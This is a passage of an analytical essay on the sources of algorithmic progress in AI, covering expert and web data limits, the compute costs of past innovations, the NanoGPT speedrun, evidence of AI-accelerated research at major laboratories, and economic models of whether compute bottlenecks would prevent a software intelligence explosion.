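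Patel and Greenblatt can both be right, because Patel asks what would happen with no expert data and Greenblatt asks what would happen with somewhat less. Greenblatt believes that losing the last two doublings of expert data would not have made a huge difference, and that progress would be less than 25% slower if each company had held its spending on expert data at about $100 million a year. Greenblatt also proposed a way to test these judgements. One team would build the later stages of training with today's methods and very little expert data, and another would use 2024 methods and a lot of expert data. Greenblatt expects the first team to do quite well, but nobody has published such a comparison.

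If research on data mostly consists of trying out datasets, AI systems could do much of it. Greenblatt has pointed out that many past improvements in pretraining data look like choices that automated researchers could have tested by training a model on each candidate and comparing the results. Patel and Han accept that data progress might speed up considerably for this reason. But Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that the filter that works best in a small run may not be best for a large one.

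The amount of text sets a harder limit. Patel and Han note that researchers can only curate a fixed stock so far. DCLM-Baseline keeps about 3.8 trillion tokens of Common Crawl. Repeating text brings diminishing returns after about four passes, which would supply roughly 15 trillion training tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion. A stricter filter would leave even less text, so future gains from web data will have to come from something other than stricter filtering.

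Synthetic data is the obvious way to stretch the supply of training data, and how far it can do so may determine whether data limits a feedback loop in AI research. Patel and Han did not test it. *Physics of Language Models* describes earlier experiments in which a model trained on a fact repeated 100 times in the same words often could not answer questions about it, but could when the training text stated the fact in varied ways. Rewriting can therefore get more out of a fixed stock of text, though it takes compute and does not add facts that the text never contained.

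## Whether small experiments could have found the major innovations

An innovation that gives most of its gain in large training runs can still take little compute to find. Before it reduces the compute needed to train a frontier model, somebody has to have the idea, a small test has to show a benefit, a larger test has to confirm it, and a laboratory has to use the method in a full training run. The idea may take no compute. The small test needs enough compute to distinguish the benefit from random variation between runs, and that amount must also be above the crossing point C*, below which the new method does worse than the old one. Confirming the benefit takes more compute, and using the method takes the entire compute budget of the final run.

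Sanderson and colleagues use the label "compute-dependent" to refer to the scale at which an advance shows its main benefits, and they note that researchers may first identify such advances in smaller experiments. People who say that an innovation "needed compute" often don't distinguish between finding it and showing its main benefits.

### What the original experiments cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the strongest open models of 2024. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the original paper. Barnett also recorded the speed of the hardware, because some methods need many chips at once but very little training.

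The experiments in the original Transformer paper, including the ablations, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. At their rated speeds, those eight chips would need five and a half days for this much computation, and a single H100, a much newer Nvidia chip, would need about 11 hours. Real training runs take longer because they achieve only part of a chip's rated speed.

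| Innovation | Year | FLOP in the original experiments |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW optimizer | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla rule | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

Excluding nine innovations that used negligible compute, the compute used to develop an innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware speed grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year. Computation per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were spending more money as well as buying cheaper compute.

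Barnett then asked how many of the innovations a cap on compute would have ruled out. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Faster ways of doing the same arithmetic are overrepresented among the innovations that fit under the GPT-2 cap. Thirteen of the 36 innovations are of this kind, including FlashAttention and various methods for splitting a model across many chips. Checking that they leave the model's quality unchanged doesn't take a long training run. They also don't reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given loss, so most measures of algorithmic progress would not count them. By the catalogue's figures, 21 of the 36 innovations fit under a cap of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly GPT-2's training compute, but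 only 9 of the 23 that change the model or its training do. Those nine include the Transformer, AdamW and rotary encoding. The Chinchilla rule exceeds the cap, as do all eight innovations from 2024.

The result for hardware has a similar weakness. Barnett could identify the hardware behind only 23 of the innovations, and none of those from 2024. The cap of eight chips would also block some methods that use almost no training compute, such as a 2021 method for spreading training over a large cluster, which used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

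Barnett's totals cover only what the original papers reported, so they leave out failed experiments, the earlier research that each paper built on, and later papers that confirmed the method at larger scale. The totals are therefore a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed, because a team with limited compute could have run smaller trials and stopped the unpromising ones sooner. The totals also differ in what they include. The figure for the Transformer mostly covers a first demonstration, while the figures for some later papers also include tests at large scale.

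The catalogue also gives every innovation equal weight, whether it cut training compute a hundredfold or by a few per cent, and Barnett leaves matching costs to gains for future work. It can include only methods that somebody noticed. If a method looked useless in small runs and nobody scaled it up, it never reached Llama 3, so a count of this kind could not detect it.

### Where compute held innovations back

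A very small experiment would have shown that the Transformer was better than the LSTM. The Transformer already had a 7.9-fold lead in runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, which one P100 chip at its rated speed performs in about a minute and a half. That figure includes improvements made after 2017, but the original design would still have had about a sixfold lead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the lead at about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. A small test would have badly underestimated how large the lead would become by 2023, but a laboratory choosing between two methods only needs to know which is better.

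Researchers had that much compute years before 2017, so a shortage of it can't explain why the Transformer wasn't invented sooner. They lacked the design, and perhaps the skill to make it work. The recent experimenters already knew how to build and tune a Transformer, and someone trying one for the first time could easily have got a worse result.

Multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing stored information, is a weaker example of compute dependence than it first appears. Josephson points out that its benefits were not obvious when it was introduced in 2019, because memory was not a major problem for the small models of the time.

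But the figures that Sanderson and colleagues take from the original 2019 paper show a large benefit even then. The decoder, the part of the model that writes the translation, became twelve times faster, taking 3.8 microseconds per token instead of 46. Translation quality hardly changed, and neither did training time, which went from 13.2 microseconds per token to 13.0. The idea had therefore succeeded in a small test before there was much demand for it. Developers used it in PaLM, Falcon and StarCoder after models grew large enough for memory to become a bottleneck. Since the method barely changes how much compute training takes, it is weak evidence about whether compute limits the discovery of methods that make training more efficient.

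Mixture-of-experts models took much longer to come into widespread use. Sanderson and colleagues trace the idea to 1991 and note that it was useful in fairly small models by 2017. Its use in the largest language models also depended on ways to spread the experts over many chips.

Small experiments helped cause the error that the Chinchilla rule corrected. According to later work cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Kaplan's team went wrong partly because it used small models and didn't count their embedding parameters. These parameters, which form the table that turns each token into numbers, make up a large share of a small model. Suppose a model with 10 million parameters has 5 million of them in this table, and one with 100 million has 15 million. The real size grows tenfold, but the counted size grows seventeenfold, from 5 million to 85 million. A scaling law fitted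 to the counted sizes will therefore overestimate how quickly the best model size grows with compute.

Kaplan's team also used the same warm-up in every run. Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate gradually rises, and a warm-up of fixed length takes up too much of a short run. Later researchers used small experiments to identify these problems, so small runs could in principle have pointed to the right rule from the start.

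The two recipes nearly agree around 10¹⁹ FLOP, though, so a researcher who tried both only at that scale would have seen no reason to switch. The mistake appears only in the trend across several scales. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments used about 2,600 times as much compute as those in the Transformer paper. Smaller experiments might have found the rule, but it is less clear that a laboratory would have changed the plan for its most expensive model based on them.

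Reinforcement learning on reasoning is the innovation that researchers would most likely have wrongly rejected after a small test, because the method needs a model that sometimes solves the problems it is trained on. Epoch AI suggests that trying it on models the size of GPT-2 would probably have been a waste of time, even though researchers could have had the idea then.

For reinforcement learning, the obstacle is the starting model's ability rather than the size of the experiment. Once somebody has trained a strong enough model, other teams can test reinforcement learning on it without repeating the pretraining. Barnett noted in 2025 that the later stages of training generally still took much less compute than pretraining. A team with only a weak model could have tried easier problems, but it would have had to guess whether the benefit would carry over to hard ones.

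### How well small rankings hold up

A few recent studies have tested how often the method that does best in small runs also does best in large ones. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 selections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that did better in small models also did better at 1 billion parameters. The ranking at 150 million parameters was right for about 80% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Each 150-million-parameter model took only about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter one, because the amount of training text grew with model size. They also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several model sizes, and none did better for the same compute.

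The accuracy depended heavily on the benchmark. Rankings on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, were reliable with a hundred-thousandth of the compute, while on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only runs at the full model size did much better than guessing. One reason small runs can fail, according to *Signal and Noise* (2025), is that models do no better than chance on some benchmarks until they are large, so small models' scores can't be usefully compared. Magnusson and colleagues partly got around this by measuring how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, instead of whether it chose that answer. For five benchmarks, including MMLU and two coding tests, this made more than 80% of the comparisons predictable with 0.01% of the compute.

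Rankings can also reverse over a much smaller change in model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times to repeat a limited collection of text. On text derived from Wikipedia, a model with 35 million parameters did better with 36 repetitions than with 24, but at 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave a loss 0.139 lower than 36 did. Larger models may memorize repeated text faster, so a small model is a poor guide to this choice.

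Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, blame many such failures on poor tuning. Small models are unusually sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. When they chose settings at random, 7.9% of the choices came close to the best achievable loss for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for one with 134 million. They could not fit a reliable scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations at each size, but 64 gave a rough law and 256 an accurate one. A researcher who tries a handful of settings may therefore rank methods by how lucky the tuning was, much as in the optimizer comparisons described earlier.

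Lourie and colleagues then applied their approach to an old dispute over where a Transformer should normalize its numbers. The original Transformer did this after each block, which made training delicate. Other researchers moved the step before each block in 2018, but a comparison in 2019 still found the old placement better for translation with plentiful data, and a theoretical analysis largely settled the question only in 2020. Lourie and colleagues reached today's answer, normalizing before each block, with about 1,500 models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. Training them all took about as much compute as training four or five models with a billion parameters.

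This is encouraging for small experiments, but the researchers knew the answer in advance, and the result was not clear-cut. When they let each design have its own loss floor, the fitted curves favoured the old placement at very large scale. They chose the new one partly because it was easier to tune and did better within the range they had measured. Estimates of the floor varied widely from one sample of runs to another, so they warn against choosing between designs by extrapolating far. They also limit their method to changes in the model, because models trained on different data may have different abilities even at the same loss.

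Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) deal with the problem by requiring several tests on *ArchSpace*, a public platform where researchers can propose new architectures and compare them with standard ones. A proposal first has to beat the standard ones across five compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. Its supporters then train a billion-parameter model on about 160 billion tokens, which takes around 10²¹ FLOP. They compare only finished runs, because the ranking can change as the learning rate falls towards the end of training.

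All of these studies stop far below the frontier. In *DataDecide*, compute rises about 45-fold between 150 million and a billion parameters. The largest pretraining runs, which Mohri and colleagues put at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, use about 500,000 times as much compute as ArchSpace's final test. Large laboratories must have much better evidence about rankings over that range, but as Wang and colleagues complain, they rarely publish which ideas they abandoned and why.

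Mistakes in ranking are most likely when the gains are small. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI companies often find improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes about 2 times, and very occasionally about 10 times. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a gain of 1.2 times lowers loss by less than 1%, which poor tuning can easily hide. A tenfold gain lowers it by about 11%. A major innovation is therefore easier to spot than a minor one, if most of its gain is already present at the scale of the test.

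### Whether researchers need runs near the frontier

Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Researchers would often see this even if small tests were fairly accurate. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, of which 10 would help at full scale, and small tests give the right result for 80% of both the good and the bad ideas. Then 8 of the good ideas and 18 of the 90 bad ones will pass, so more than two-thirds of the ideas that looked good will fail in a large run. The small tests still reduce the number of expensive confirmation runs from 100 to 26.

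Paino's remark is therefore good evidence that confirming an idea takes compute, and weaker evidence that small tests are uninformative. The two good ideas that failed the small test are a separate problem, because a laboratory is unlikely to test an idea in a large run after it has failed a small one, and so may never learn that it was wrong to reject the idea.

Josephson worries about ideas of this second kind. He argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that some would have looked unpromising or even harmful at small scale. Laboratories with more compute would then have an advantage in research as well as in training, and a software intelligence explosion would be harder. The argument fits reinforcement learning on reasoning well but fits the Transformer badly, at least at the discovery stage. Josephson acknowledges that nearly all the compute-dependent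 advances his team could find were the Transformer and its derivatives.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers the objection that only experiments near the frontier matter, such as those that use 1% of a laboratory's compute. He replies that researchers might be able to extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller shares. He also argues that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years, and it has not. The largest training runs have grown much faster over that period than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run fewer experiments of nearly that size.

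Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more compute than most outside researchers have. Laboratories may be able to learn from experiments of this size which methods will work at the frontier, without constantly running them at full scale.

Barnett's figures give some support to both Josephson and Davidson. The compute used in the original experiments grew about 2.5 times a year, so researchers were working at larger and larger scales, as Josephson says. But the training compute of notable models grew about 4.1 times a year. Relative to those models, the experiments shrank by a factor of about 1.6 a year, or 18 over six years, and laboratories still adopted the resulting methods. We would expect this if Davidson is right, although the figures omit any undisclosed confirmation runs that laboratories did later.

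Whether small experiments could have found the major innovations depends largely on whether a useful test needs a fixed amount of compute or a fixed share of the final run. If a new method overtakes the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP, that threshold stays the same as training runs grow, so testing the method gets easier every year for a laboratory with a growing budget. Forethought similarly describes pools of possible methods that open up as compute increases. If instead methods tend to fail at untried scales, for example because training becomes unstable, each new generation of models needs its own confirmation runs, and the compute those runs need grows with the largest training runs.

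Davidson's point that progress has not slowed is hard to assess. Amplification of old innovations could have kept the measured rate steady even if discoveries became rarer. Estimates of that rate are also too uncertain to rule out a moderate slowdown. The number of AI researchers also rose over the same ten years, which could have made up for a shortage of large experiments.

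## Research effort as the source of the gains

The Transformer is a good example of what researchers contribute. If nobody had thought of it, laboratories could have kept building larger LSTMs without achieving any compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM. Growing compute widened the Transformer's lead, but only after researchers had invented it.

Researchers also do a lot of less glamorous work, such as fixing failures that appear only in large training runs. A laboratory that can't fix them gets little from extra chips. Better data takes effort too, since someone had to work out how to collect and filter the text behind the 12-fold gain in Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026).

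Almost everyone agrees that algorithmic progress requires research effort, but it is harder to say how much more progress extra effort would bring if the stock of chips stayed the same. If researchers already have more good ideas than they have the compute to test, ten times as many researchers might achieve little more.

### Why long-run trends cannot settle it

The number of researchers, the compute they use and the efficiency of their methods have all risen together for years. Suppose that research effort doubles once a year, compute doubles twice and software efficiency doubles 1.5 times. Suppose also that each doubling of effort adds *a* doublings of efficiency, and each doubling of compute adds *b*. The record then implies only that

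a + 2b = 1.5

The gains could come entirely from research effort (a = 1.5, b = 0), entirely from compute (a = 0, b = 0.75), or from both (a = b = 0.5). All three explanations fit every year perfectly, and another decade of the same growth would not distinguish them. But if only compute stopped growing, efficiency would grow by 1.5 doublings a year under the first explanation, none under the second and half a doubling under the third.

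Rapid progress may also increase both staff and compute, because it attracts investors, who pay for more researchers and more chips. Progress, staff and compute would then tend to rise together even if one of the two inputs contributed nothing to progress.

A case in which research effort changed a lot and compute did not would be more informative. A public programming contest comes close, because its rules fix the hardware. The large AI laboratories offer another test, because AI systems began doing much of the laboratories' research in 2026.

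### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. The model starts from the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and has to reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. Each record is set by a new version of the training code. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, making it 31 times faster.

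METR classified all 77 records in April 2026 and published the results in *Notes*, its series of informal research updates. Most of the speed-up came from fairly simple changes. Record 12, for example, gained 30% mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software library. Shallow and moderate contributions, such as adjusting a setting or adapting a known method, together made training about 21 times faster. Deeper ideas made it only about 1.5 times faster again.

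Most of the ideas also came from outside the contest. Methods that contestants imported directly gave a combined speed-up of 6.7 times, methods they adapted gave 3.0 times, and their own inventions gave 1.6 times, or about 14% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, the Muon optimizer, but the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. After January 2025 the share of inventions rose to a third, as contestants ran out of existing methods to borrow.

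METR also asked two prolific contributors how much work the records took. Their answers suggest about 16 hours of labour for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,400 at $150 an hour. If that rate had applied throughout, the 31-fold speed-up would have taken about 5,500 hours, less than three years of one person's full-time work. This estimate is very rough, and it excludes the much larger effort that went into developing the borrowed methods.

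AI agents appear in four of the records, each alongside a human. One agent sped up the calculation of the loss, and another found that the compiled code ignored one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four contributions as deep, but they looked much like other recent records. Nobody disclosed how many failed attempts came before them or how much a person had guided the agent.

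METR later tested agents directly, giving them 32 H100s to improve on a record from March 2026. The older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found only improvements that disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress. But the most successful agents were better value than human contributors only up to a budget of about $3,000, which would pay a person for an improvement of little more than 1%. Compute for experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most attempts, though METR thinks its setup encouraged wasteful experiments.

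The speedrun rules out amplification as the source of its gains, because the training run never grew. People can evidently find large gains without training a bigger model. But the contest doesn't separate research effort from experiment compute, because nobody tracked how many trials the contestants ran, and each new record reduced the chip time needed for the next trial. By March 2026, the chip time once needed for one full run was enough for 31.

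The prize is also for speed, so it rewards code that only uses the chips more fully, which does not count as a compute-equivalent gain. Whitfill and Gundlach have each estimated that the FLOP needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of only about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, counting from OpenAI's original training run in 2019.

A fixed target also rewards tricks that work only for that target. A setting that helps a 124-million-parameter model reach a loss of 3.28 may do nothing for a model a thousand times larger. Some discoveries, such as Muon, do transfer, but METR's list of records can't show what share would.

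### More AI labour at Google DeepMind

AI systems almost certainly do a lot of work inside the laboratories now. Epoch AI found that in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the share of working days on which a contributor merged code representing very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In another of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher achieves.

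Google DeepMind's experience suggests that more code does not necessarily mean faster progress. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that its progress had not sped up significantly. Its internal index of model capability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organizational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

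The simplest explanation is that writing code was not holding the research back. Another possible explanation, given the 88% figure, is that research effort had grown much less than the amount of AI-written code implies. Either way, the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of research effort.

The head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic a few weeks later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. He was speaking to the Financial Times after Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems help researchers design architectures, tune settings,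 generate training data and find bugs, but that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

The two statements could both be true. AI could have become much more useful within weeks, or it could have been helping all along to maintain a rate of progress that would otherwise have slowed. It may also have helped Google release models more often without making each one much more efficient to train. The October statement is the better evidence, because it compares progress with an earlier trend, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave a general impression.

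### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss shows a much clearer acceleration. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of its models and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it. At these rates, it fell by less than 0.1 from 2022 to early 2026, then by almost 0.12 in the next nine months.

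The earlier line covers a period when OpenAI's pretraining barely improved, so the sevenfold ratio partly reflects an unusually slow start. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

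Models still became far more capable in those years because developers made progress in the later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, so a flat loss curve does not show that research had stopped.

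*gw's Shortform*, by a LessWrong user (gw, 2026), proposes a more ordinary explanation of the 2026 acceleration than AI systems helping OpenAI find better methods. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. It then fixed the problems, applied the accumulated research all at once and used the larger supply of chips it had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. gw doesn't claim to have proved this account, but thinks anyone proposing another explanation should have to show that it is better, and criticizes METR for leaving this one out.

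A rough calculation shows that catching up on compute could explain a good deal. Pachocki associates the start of groundbreaking results in mathematics with a model whose loss was about 0.76. Suppose loss above the floor scales as compute to the power −0.1, close to the exponents measured for Transformers. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.3, getting from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 17 times as much effective compute, or about two years of growth at the historical rate for notable models of 4.1 times a year. If the floor is 0.5, it takes about 95 times as much, and after two years of growth in compute, better methods and data would have to supply the remaining factor of 5 to 6. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor or how much compute the models used.

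Data could also account for some of the fall. The test text is OpenAI's own code, so a model trained on more code, or on similar code, should do better on it even if its architecture is no more efficient. Raschka cites deciding how much code to include as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining.

Part of the acceleration might come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the losses may not have been corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a tokenizer cuts text into fewer, longer tokens, the average loss per token rises even when the model predicts the text equally well. An uncorrected change would therefore hide some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the later acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small. Mowshowitz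 doubts that this explains the acceleration, and it would be surprising if an artefact accounted for all of a fall this large.

The forecast by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, fits poorly with the idea that AI labour caused the acceleration. He writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Lorica interprets these as advances that AI helps to make. If so, Pachocki expects AI's main effect on pretraining to come after the fall in loss that METR measured. AI may still have helped with the engineering in 2026, but the published curve can't show how much. Kaplan has since released Anthropic's loss curve, which is also plotted against time and doesn't show this either.

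### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which implies that progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

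The doubling comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because the method understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

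Outsiders cannot check the most important step in the argument, which is attributing the faster progress to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress did the same only in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak to have caused OpenAI's acceleration, so Anthropic's may be the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. On this view, Anthropic sped up because of a better method,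 with little contribution from AI labour.

This is a serious objection, because OpenAI's faster rate continued well after the first reasoning models. A doubled rate can evidently persist without help from AI researchers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links the earlier acceleration to reasoning models, though it notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning and more compute for answering questions in the same few months. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent training has not focused on such conditions, so the index may partly measure what developers chose to train for.

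METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, which fits nostalgebraist's timing. It disagrees about why progress remained fast afterwards, but its reasons are redacted. The published scores aren't enough to settle the disagreement. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted them and found that they also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The jump could come from model size, in which case only the smaller increase in the rate would need another explanation.

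If METR is right, research effort must have grown by far more than progress did. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) guesses that doubling overall progress would now take about ten times the research labour, since researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report that using internal models has increased their productivity 12-fold. The two figures are surprisingly close, but the first depends on a simple model and the second on the staff's own impressions.

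Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if AI labour did double progress while training compute grew no faster than before, then extra research effort can help without faster growth in compute. That is evidence against the most extreme view of compute as a bottleneck, but not against a milder one in which compute eventually limits progress to several times its present pace. Davidson notes that the inference would be weaker if hiring or experiment compute had grown much faster at the same time.

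Anthropic's training runs also kept growing, so compute was far from fixed in this case. Older innovations could keep yielding larger gains, and researchers could keep looking for methods that work only at new scales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no clear bottleneck ahead. Davidson gives this finding less weight, because METR was not confident in it and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

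## Compute for experiments as an input to discovery

A researcher with an idea for a better method usually needs chips to test it. If a laboratory increases its researchers tenfold, whether human or AI, but keeps the same stock of chips, each researcher gets a tenth as much compute for experiments. The benefit of the extra effort then depends on how well careful thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

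### How effort and experiments combine

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the improvement of algorithms with the equation

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of a laboratory's algorithms, K its experiment compute, L its research effort and θ a constant. The exponent φ is below 1 if each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is below 1 if people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. F combines the two inputs into one:

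F(K, L) = [γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution.

If σ is above 1, effort and compute are substitutes. Enough effort can make up for any shortage of compute, and F grows without limit as L does. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^γ · L^(1−γ). F still has no ceiling, but effort has diminishing returns, and with equal weights a hundredfold rise in effort raises F only tenfold. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements. As L grows, its term in the formula shrinks towards zero and F approaches a ceiling of γ^(1/ρ) · K, which only more compute can raise.

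The table shows what the formula gives with equal weights when both inputs start at 1 and only effort grows.

| Elasticity σ | F with 100 times the effort | F with 10,000 times | F with unlimited effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 | 2,550 | No ceiling |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 10 | 100 | No ceiling |
| 0.83 (complements) | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.71 (complements) | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

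The elasticity strongly affects whether a software intelligence explosion would follow once AI systems can do all of a researcher's work. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L would grow in proportion to A. Whitfill and Wu show that growth becomes explosive if φ + λ is above 1 when the inputs are substitutes, if φ + (1 − γ)λ is above 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case, and if φ alone is above 1 when they are complements. If φ is 0.5, λ is 0.7 and γ is 0.5, these values are 1.2, 0.85 and 0.5, so growth is explosive only when the inputs are substitutes. A field that met the condition for complements would already be accelerating with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

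Tadepalli's simulations of the feedback loop model when AI labour can replace human labour. Tadepalli leaves a full account of compute's role in research to later work.

### Estimating the elasticity from laboratories' spending

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to changing prices. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages. A laboratory that keeps spending the same share of its research budget on compute will end up with twice as much compute per researcher, which implies an elasticity of 1. If it buys more than that, it is replacing labour with compute, and the elasticity is above 1. If the companies minimize their costs, then

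ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. The slope of a line through the data is therefore an estimate of σ.

The data consist of 27 yearly observations from DeepMind (2014 to 2024), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and DeepSeek (from 2023), although the stated years add up to only 25. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This means that when compute became half as expensive relative to wages, laboratories used about six times as much of it per employee. This evidence suggests that compute and researchers' effort are strong substitutes.

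Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. They replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can afford:

E = x · K/T

where T is training compute and x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a run with a thousandth of the frontier's compute is as informative as a full one, x is 1,000. This adds a term for training compute to the equation:

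ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) · ln T + constant

The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research effort and near-frontier experiments, fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra effort achieves nothing without a matching increase in near-frontier experiments.

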